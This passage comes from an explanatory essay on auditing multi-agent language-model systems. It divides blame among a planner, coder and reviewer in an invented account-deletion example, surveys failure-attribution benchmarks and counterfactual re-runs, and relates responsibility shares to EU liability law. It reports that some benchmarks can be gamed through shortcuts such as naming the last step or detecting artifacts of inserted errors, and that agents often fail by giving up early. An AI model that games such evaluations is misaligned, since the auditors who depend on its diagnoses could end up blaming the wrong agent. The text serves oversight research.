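- each agent's policy, or a way to re-run the system with something changed.

Some definitions need fewer. Passive responsibility, for instance, needs only the log and the rules if nothing in the environment is random.

### A planner, a coder and a reviewer

Suppose a company asks three language-model agents to delete the accounts of inactive customers. (The example and its numbers are invented.) A planner writes instructions, which may be clear or vague about what "inactive" means. A coder then writes a script, carefully or hastily. At the same time, a reviewer works from the same instructions and prepares thorough or superficial tests. The chance that the script is faulty depends on the first two agents:

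| Instructions | Careful coder | Hasty coder |
|---|---|---|
| clear | 0 | 0.2 |
| vague | 0.3 | 0.8 |

Thorough tests catch 90 percent of faulty scripts, and superficial tests catch none. A faulty script that gets through deletes records of active customers.

In the run under audit, the instructions were vague, the coder was hasty, the tests were superficial, and the company lost the records. If we treat these actions as the strategy profile, the risk was 0.8, all of it avoidable. To divide it by Mu and Najib's method, we need the lowest risk the other agents could have achieved while some agents kept to what they did:

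| Agents that keep to what they did | Lowest risk |
|---|---|
| none | 0 |
| planner | 0.03 |
| coder | 0.02 |
| reviewer | 0 |
| planner and coder | 0.08 |
| planner and reviewer | 0.3 |
| coder and reviewer | 0.2 |
| all three | 0.8 |

The Shapley shares are 0.27 for the planner, 0.215 for the coder and 0.315 for the reviewer. The reviewer has the largest share because thorough tests alone would have cut the risk from 0.8 to 0.08. Under Baier and colleagues' strategic definitions, the reviewer has no responsibility, since even thorough tests miss one faulty script in ten. Only the planner and the coder together could have ruled out the harm, so each gets 1/2.

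Changing any one of the five inputs changes the shares of avoidable risk:

| Input | Change | Planner | Coder | Reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| – | none | 0.27 | 0.215 | 0.315 |
| Outcome | a faulty script, whether or not it runs | 0.45 | 0.35 | 0 |
| Boundaries | coder and reviewer count as one agent | 0.315 | 0.485 (joint) | 0.485 (joint) |
| Log | a recovered message shows that the planner was clear | 0 | 0.11 | 0.09 |
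| Environment | thorough tests catch only half of faulty scripts | 0.35 | 0.275 | 0.175 |
| Policies | the planner is vague only one time in ten | 0.03 | 0.12 | 0.11 |

The environment model affects the reviewer's share of responsibility most, moving it from the largest to the smallest if the reviewer's tests were never much good. It is also unclear whether the coder received the recovered message. If the software connecting the agents dropped it, part of the failure lies with a component that isn't a player in this game.

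What the agents knew affects their blame but not these shares. If the reviewer has correct beliefs about the other two agents, its blameworthiness is $0.8 - 0.08 = 0.72$. Suppose the log shows that someone had told the reviewer the script would run only on a copy of the database, and that the reviewer saw a 5 percent chance that this was wrong. Its blameworthiness then falls to $0.05 \times 0.72 = 0.036$.

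### Tracing failures by reading the log

Researchers on language-model agents use the term "failure attribution" for finding the agent and step responsible for a failure. Who&When, the benchmark that established this task in 2025, contains 184 failed runs by teams of agents. People labelled each run with the responsible agent and the decisive step. The 126 runs by algorithm-designed teams average 8.7 steps, and the 58 runs by human-designed teams average 51.6.

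Early results were poor. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (Naagarajan and Streif, 2026) reports that the original study's step accuracies were 25.5 and 8.8 percent on the two groups of runs. *AgenTracer* (2025) found that the best reasoning models were generally less than 10 percent accurate. It also introduced a model with 8 billion parameters, trained on runs labelled by replay and deliberate fault injection, that beat much larger models by up to 18 percent.

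By 2026 accuracy had roughly doubled or tripled. In *CatchBench*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) had eleven language models read the 126 shorter runs and name the decisive step, and GPT-5.5 did best. In a separate test, the newer GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 were right in 45 to 50 percent of cases, so a better model alone didn't solve the problem. The models saw at most 1,500 characters of each step, which may have left out some evidence.

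Two other benchmarks have slightly different tasks. The task in AFTraj is to identify the first faulty turn, and in Aegis it is to identify all the faulty agents. Xu and Gao (2026) tested several methods on both benchmarks in *Auditing Failure Attribution*.

| Benchmark | Answer required | Method | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When, algorithm-designed teams | step | original study (2025) | 25.5% |
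| Who&When, algorithm-designed teams | step | GPT-5.5 | 45.2% |
| Who&When, algorithm-designed teams | step | best published result found by Naagarajan and Streif | 51.6% |
| Who&When, hand-designed teams | step | original study (2025) | 8.8% |
| Who&When, hand-designed teams | step | best published result found by Naagarajan and Streif | 28% |
| AFTraj | first faulty turn | classifier reading a model's internal activations | 62.0% |
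| AFTraj | first faulty turn | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 60.7% |
| Aegis | exact set of faulty agents | GPT-4.1 | 20.7% |

The last row is closest to what dividing responsibility requires, because several agents can be at fault. GPT-4.1 is an old model, though, and current ones may do better.

Much recent work is about which parts of a long log a model should read. *CoLFA* (Luo, Ling and Fang, 2026) starts from the final result and works backwards through the messages in which one agent handed work to another. The model then gets detailed records of the connected steps and a brief overview of the rest. Across four combinations of benchmark and model, this method beat the most accurate of ten rivals by 1.84 to 3.26 percent while using 66 to 90 percent fewer tokens. Runs in one of the benchmarks, LongRCA, average 156 steps, about three times as long as the longer Who&When runs.

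Specialised training also helps with the simpler task of naming the responsible agent. In *When Harnesses Evolve, Which Models Should Follow?*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2026) repeatedly improved a 9-billion-parameter model together with the software around it. On the TraceElephant benchmark, the model's accuracy at this task was 14 percentage points higher than that of the much larger DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

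### What the accuracy scores measure

High scores on these benchmarks don't always come from understanding the failure. Naagarajan and Streif examined simulated customer-service agents and found that, in three groups of runs, always naming the last step as the decisive one was right 67 to 96 percent of the time. Most of these agents had failed by giving up early, and the labelling convention counts the point where an agent gives up as the decisive step.

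Naagarajan and Streif then looked for actions that had made success impossible. They replayed each run and checked after every step whether the correct actions could still complete the task. Only 66 of 596 failures, or 11 percent, contained such an action. In the rest, the agent could still have succeeded until the end of the run, so no single step in the log can be identified as the point of failure. The proportion varies greatly with the agent and the task. In one set of runs by GPT-4.1 on telecom support, 87 percent of failures contained an action that verifiably made success impossible.

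Deliberately inserted errors can have the opposite problem of being too easy to spot. *Who&When Pro*, a successor to the 2025 benchmark, has 12,326 failed runs. It replays part of a successful run exactly, inserts an error, and lets the agents continue. According to *ReCast* (2026), *Who&When Pro* kept only the errors that turned success into failure. These labels have a sound causal basis, since the same run succeeded without the error.

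But Xu and Gao found that a simple word-counting classifier could pick out the inserted error in 95 to 100 percent of runs from two of the systems. It read each step's recorded reasoning without comparing it with other steps, so it couldn't have checked whether a claim was true. In one of these systems, the recorded reasoning also stopped right after the error. Models trained on that system's labels scored almost 100 percent, but their scores fell by 31 to 99 points when Xu and Gao added plausible reasoning to the later steps. An auditor who used such a model to diagnose natural failures could confidently blame the wrong agent.

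### Re-running the system with one change

Most of these benchmarks define the decisive step counterfactually, and *Who Broke the System?* (2026) states the definition formally. Correcting a step in a failed run means replacing only that step's action with the ideal action, then letting the agents and the environment continue under the same policies. The decisive step is the earliest one whose correction turns failure into success, and the responsible agent is the one that acted in it.

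This resembles Baier and colleagues' causal backward responsibility, because the other agents keep their strategies and can react to the change. But it tests only one action at a time, so, as with the but-for test, nobody counts as responsible when there were two errors and either alone would have ruined the task.

In the method proposed alongside this definition, a language model reads the log and estimates what would have happened, without carrying out the replacement. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, object that a reader of finished logs can't tell a cause of failure from something that merely accompanied it. They want investigators to restore the system to an earlier state, change one thing and run it. They had two language models classify 41 papers on agent failure. One model found only one paper that restored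 a state and continued with the same agent, and the other found three.

Even real re-runs can mislead when outcomes are partly random. In the deletion example, the records survive with probability 0.8 if we correct only the planner, 0.7 if we correct only the coder and 0.92 if we correct only the reviewer. Suppose an auditor re-runs each correction once and chooses the earliest that works, with the coder listed before the reviewer. The auditor will hold the planner responsible 80 percent of the time, the coder 14 percent and the reviewer between 5 and 6 percent, although correcting the reviewer would have helped most. *Repairs for Whom?* (2026) describes a debugging method that requires success in two of three re-runs. That requirement would not help here, because it would raise the planner's figure to about 90 percent.

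Simultaneous moves cause another difficulty. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026), which introduced TraceElephant, defines the failure step as the earliest one after which every feasible continuation fails. This definition is based on power, since it locates the moment when the agents together could no longer prevent the failure. But the coder and the reviewer acted at the same time, and a log has to list one of them first. Whichever agent is listed second is then responsible. For example, if the coder is listed first, thorough tests by the reviewer could still have saved the records at that point, so the reviewer is responsible. To avoid this, the definition would have to treat their joint action as a single step.

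In *ReplayRCA*, Canale and Soulis (2026) deal with luck by repeating each re-run and adding a control. They collected 62 failed runs in which an agent had done office work, such as paying refunds, for a simulated online shop. A second model read each run and replaced one action. The original agent then continued from that point five times with the change and five times without it. The score is the difference between the two success rates.

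The control matters because restarting at a random step without changing anything led to success 28 percent of the time. The best of 13 models, Grok 4.7, raised the success rate by 51 percentage points, but none of the differences between models was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. There were five runs that no model repaired.

This score is close to marginal contribution, the amount by which one agent could have improved the result with the others' strategies fixed. In the deletion example, ideal corrections would score 0.6 for the planner, 0.5 for the coder and 0.72 for the reviewer. However, Canale and Soulis tested only one worker at a time, and a successful repair may not undo the original mistake. GPT-6 Astra came eighth, but it would have come first if they had scored models on choosing the same step as most other models.

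| Method | Nearest definition | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| A model reads the log | passive responsibility (the but-for test) | estimates the counterfactual without running it |
| Earliest correction that works | causal backward responsibility | ignores joint causes |
| Earliest point of no return | strategic backward responsibility | depends on how the log orders simultaneous moves |
| Repeated re-runs with a control | marginal contribution | depends on the quality of the proposed correction |
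| Shapley value over changed steps | share of lost performance | divides responsibility among steps, not agents |

The method in the last row, from *Causal Agent Replay* (2026), resamples steps under the same policy and measures how the distribution of outcomes shifts. It is the closest of these methods to the graded definitions, but its validation used only synthetic examples with known causes.

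### How faithful a re-run can be

To re-run part of a system, an auditor first has to recreate the situation before the change. *Repair or Resample?* (2026) describes a method that restarts the system from the beginning, with replay software returning the recorded answer whenever an agent calls a model or a tool. The software stops if a call doesn't match the record. From the chosen step onwards, everything runs live.

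Pakhomov and Nijkamp tested how well a different approach, saving and restoring snapshots, reproduces the original run. In their test environment, tools failed at random with probability 0.05 or 0.2. They restored 24 snapshots several times each. The restored copies always agreed with one another but diverged from the original run in 9 cases at the lower failure rate and 20 at the higher one. The snapshots had left out the position in the sequence of random numbers that decided when tools failed. When they saved that position too, all 24 matched the original run.

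The test used a fixed policy instead of a language model, and the final results never differed. Still, it shows that the theoretical choice between keeping luck fixed and drawing it again can depend on an engineering detail. Determining causal responsibility for a particular run requires keeping luck fixed. With commercially hosted models, an auditor may be unable to reproduce the same luck and can then only estimate probabilities, which is enough to calculate shares of avoidable risk but not to establish what would have happened in that run.

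The re-run must also use the same agents that were deployed. *Repairs for Whom?* examines what goes wrong when the re-run uses a different policy. A correction that lets a strong substitute model succeed might not help the weaker model that failed.

### What the records should contain

None of this works without adequate records. Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Agents*, ask what must be true of a system before an audit can reach a defensible verdict. They list five conditions:

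- the record shows the relevant actions in enough detail to reconstruct them;
- it covers the whole process, including retries, approvals and handovers;
- it contains the facts needed to decide whether an action broke a rule;
- it links each action to those responsible for it;
- nobody can alter it without detection.

Suppose the company requires scripts to be approved before they touch live data. If the log has no field for approvals, an auditor can't tell whether the coder broke the rule, however many events the log contains.

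Nian and colleagues define two measures for the fourth condition. Attribution completeness is the fraction of actions for which an auditor can recover the full chain of responsibility, such as user, agent, skill, tool and service. Attribution chain depth is the average length of the recovered chains. Suppose a log has four actions and the auditor recovers chains of 4, 4, 3 and 1 components, of which only the first three are complete. Attribution completeness is then 0.75, and attribution chain depth is 3.

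Both measures describe the evidence, but they don't determine how to divide responsibility. In the deletion example, a complete chain could run from the user through the planner, the coder and the script to the database. That chain would leave out the reviewer, who delegated nothing but has the largest share of the avoidable risk. Nian and colleagues recognise that joint behaviour requires recovering a network of interactions instead of a chain. Greater depth isn't an improvement in itself, since a system that delegates more will have longer chains. Nian and colleagues use depth only as a diagnostic.

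Better records don't have to slow agents down much. Nian and colleagues report that checking actions before execution and writing tamper-evident records added a median of 8.3 milliseconds. They also found 617 security problems in six prominent open-source projects, which suggests that many systems lack even basic security.

Solozobov (2026), in *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty*, is more pessimistic about agents. He compares how fully four kinds of automated system can fill in a six-part record of each decision, including its context, its logic and any human override. Systems that follow fixed rules can fill in five of the six parts by design, while systems of AI agents can't fully fill in any. He bases these ratings on his own analysis, not on measurements of working systems, but his explanation is plausible. Agents split one decision into many, often across companies, so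 no single record contains the whole decision.

### Agents from several organisations

The five inputs are hardest to obtain when agents belong to different owners. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, distinguishes three levels of shared governance. One organisation may control every agent, several may agree on common rules, or agents may meet on the open internet with no central authority. The deploying organisation has less power to act on its own at each successive level.

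A company's power to audit also depends on how much of the system it controls. If it controls every agent, it can re-run the whole system. If its agents interact with partners' agents under shared rules, it may get the partners' logs but not their models. On the open internet, it may not know who operated the other agent.

Reid and colleagues warn that failures can arise from interactions that no single organisation's controls can cover. For example, suppose one firm's purchasing agent repeats an order if it gets no confirmation within a minute, and another firm's sales agent takes two minutes to confirm when it is busy. Each policy passes its owner's tests, but together they produce duplicate orders.

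Searching for the decisive step would attribute this failure to a single step, probably the second order. The Shapley value assigns each agent half the responsibility, because either firm could have prevented the failure by changing its policy. The equal split describes the failure better, but neither firm could have calculated it from its own records.

### Large teams, copies and missing players

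Exact Shapley shares are impractical to compute for large teams because there are so many coalitions. An auditor can instead estimate an agent's share by averaging its contribution over a random sample of joining orders rather than all of them. Because each contribution lies between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality implies that 738 random orders are enough to estimate one agent's share to within 0.05 with a probability of at least 95 percent. The required number of orders does not depend on the number of agents.

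If an auditor can't calculate the risks and has to estimate each one from a single re-run, the number rises to about 3,000 orders, or 6,000 runs per agent. An error of 0.05 is far too large if the total avoidable risk is 0.01, and reducing the error to 0.001 would take 2,500 times as many runs.

The definition compares agents with the best they could have done, but nobody can calculate the best policy of a language model. Sampling doesn't solve this deeper problem. An auditor could compare the agent with a stronger model or a human expert instead, but the shares would then depend on that choice.

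It can be unclear whether copies of one model count as one agent or several. Suppose the company runs two copies of the reviewer, and both prepare superficial tests. If one set of thorough tests would have been as good as two, the copies have a combined share of 0.435, compared with 0.315 for a single reviewer. If thorough tests would have helped only when both copies prepared them, the combined share is 0.195. The risk is 0.8 in all three cases.

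Whether an audit should count two copies of a model as one agent or two depends on the counterfactual it considers. Retraining the model would change both copies, so an audit of the model should treat them as one agent. An audit of how the company instructed each copy could treat them as two.

Policies are also uncertain. If the planner was vague in 2 of 20 recorded runs, a 95 percent confidence interval for how often it is vague runs from about 1 to 32 percent. If the other two agents always behave as they did in this run, the planner's share is 0.27 times that frequency, so it could be from 0.003 to 0.086. A Blackstone-consistent method, which avoids over-blaming, would assign it no more than 0.003. A model update adds uncertainty because older runs may no longer describe the current policy.

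The most important omission may be the people. In the deletion example, someone gave the coder's script access to the live database. If we add this operator as a fourth player who could have prevented all the harm by refusing access, the shares become:

| Players | Planner | Coder | Reviewer | Operator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| agents only | 0.27 | 0.215 | 0.315 | – |
| agents and operator | 0.18 | 0.15 | 0.22 | 0.25 |

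The operator now has the largest share. Leaving the operator out moves this share to the agents, and the total is still 0.8, so a reader couldn't tell from the result that someone was missing. The developer of the underlying model is another candidate for inclusion, because they could have trained it to ask what "inactive" meant.

### Responsibility shares and liability law

Liability law applies to the people and companies that the agents-only game leaves out. The European Union's Product Liability Directive of 2024 treats software, including AI, as a product and makes manufacturers liable for damage from defects without proof of fault. Member states are due to apply it to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. In 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive that would have let courts, in some cases, presume a causal link between a defendant's fault and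 an AI system's output. It withdrew the proposal in 2025.

A share of responsibility doesn't determine whether a product was defective. The reviewer's share of 0.315 measures how much risk its superficial tests added compared with its best possible policy. Under the directive, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. A reviewer agent could fall well short of its best possible policy and still meet that standard.

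An agent's share of responsibility also doesn't determine who has to pay. An AI agent has no money, so a court must decide whether its developer, its deployer or someone else is liable for it. If two companies are liable under the directive for the same damage, the injured person can claim the full amount from either. A company responsible for a small part of the risk might therefore have to pay everything and then try to recover some of it from the other.

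A numerical share could be most useful in that later dispute between the companies. National law governs that dispute, and a court could also consider factors such as contracts between the companies or how careless each one was.

Under the directive, individuals can claim compensation for destroyed data, unless the data was used for professional purposes. The company in the example therefore couldn't use it to claim for its lost customer records, however responsibility is divided among the three agents. A customer who lost private photographs along with an account might have a claim.

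The law and the definitions also differ on proof. Under the directive, courts can order a company to disclose evidence and presume a defect if the company refuses. They can also presume a defect or a causal link when technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove and the claimant shows that the defect or link is likely. These rules protect injured people when records are incomplete, whereas Blackstone-consistent methods resolve uncertainty in favour of the agents. An auditor who used such a method to advise a court would need to explain that its low figures partly reflect missing evidence.
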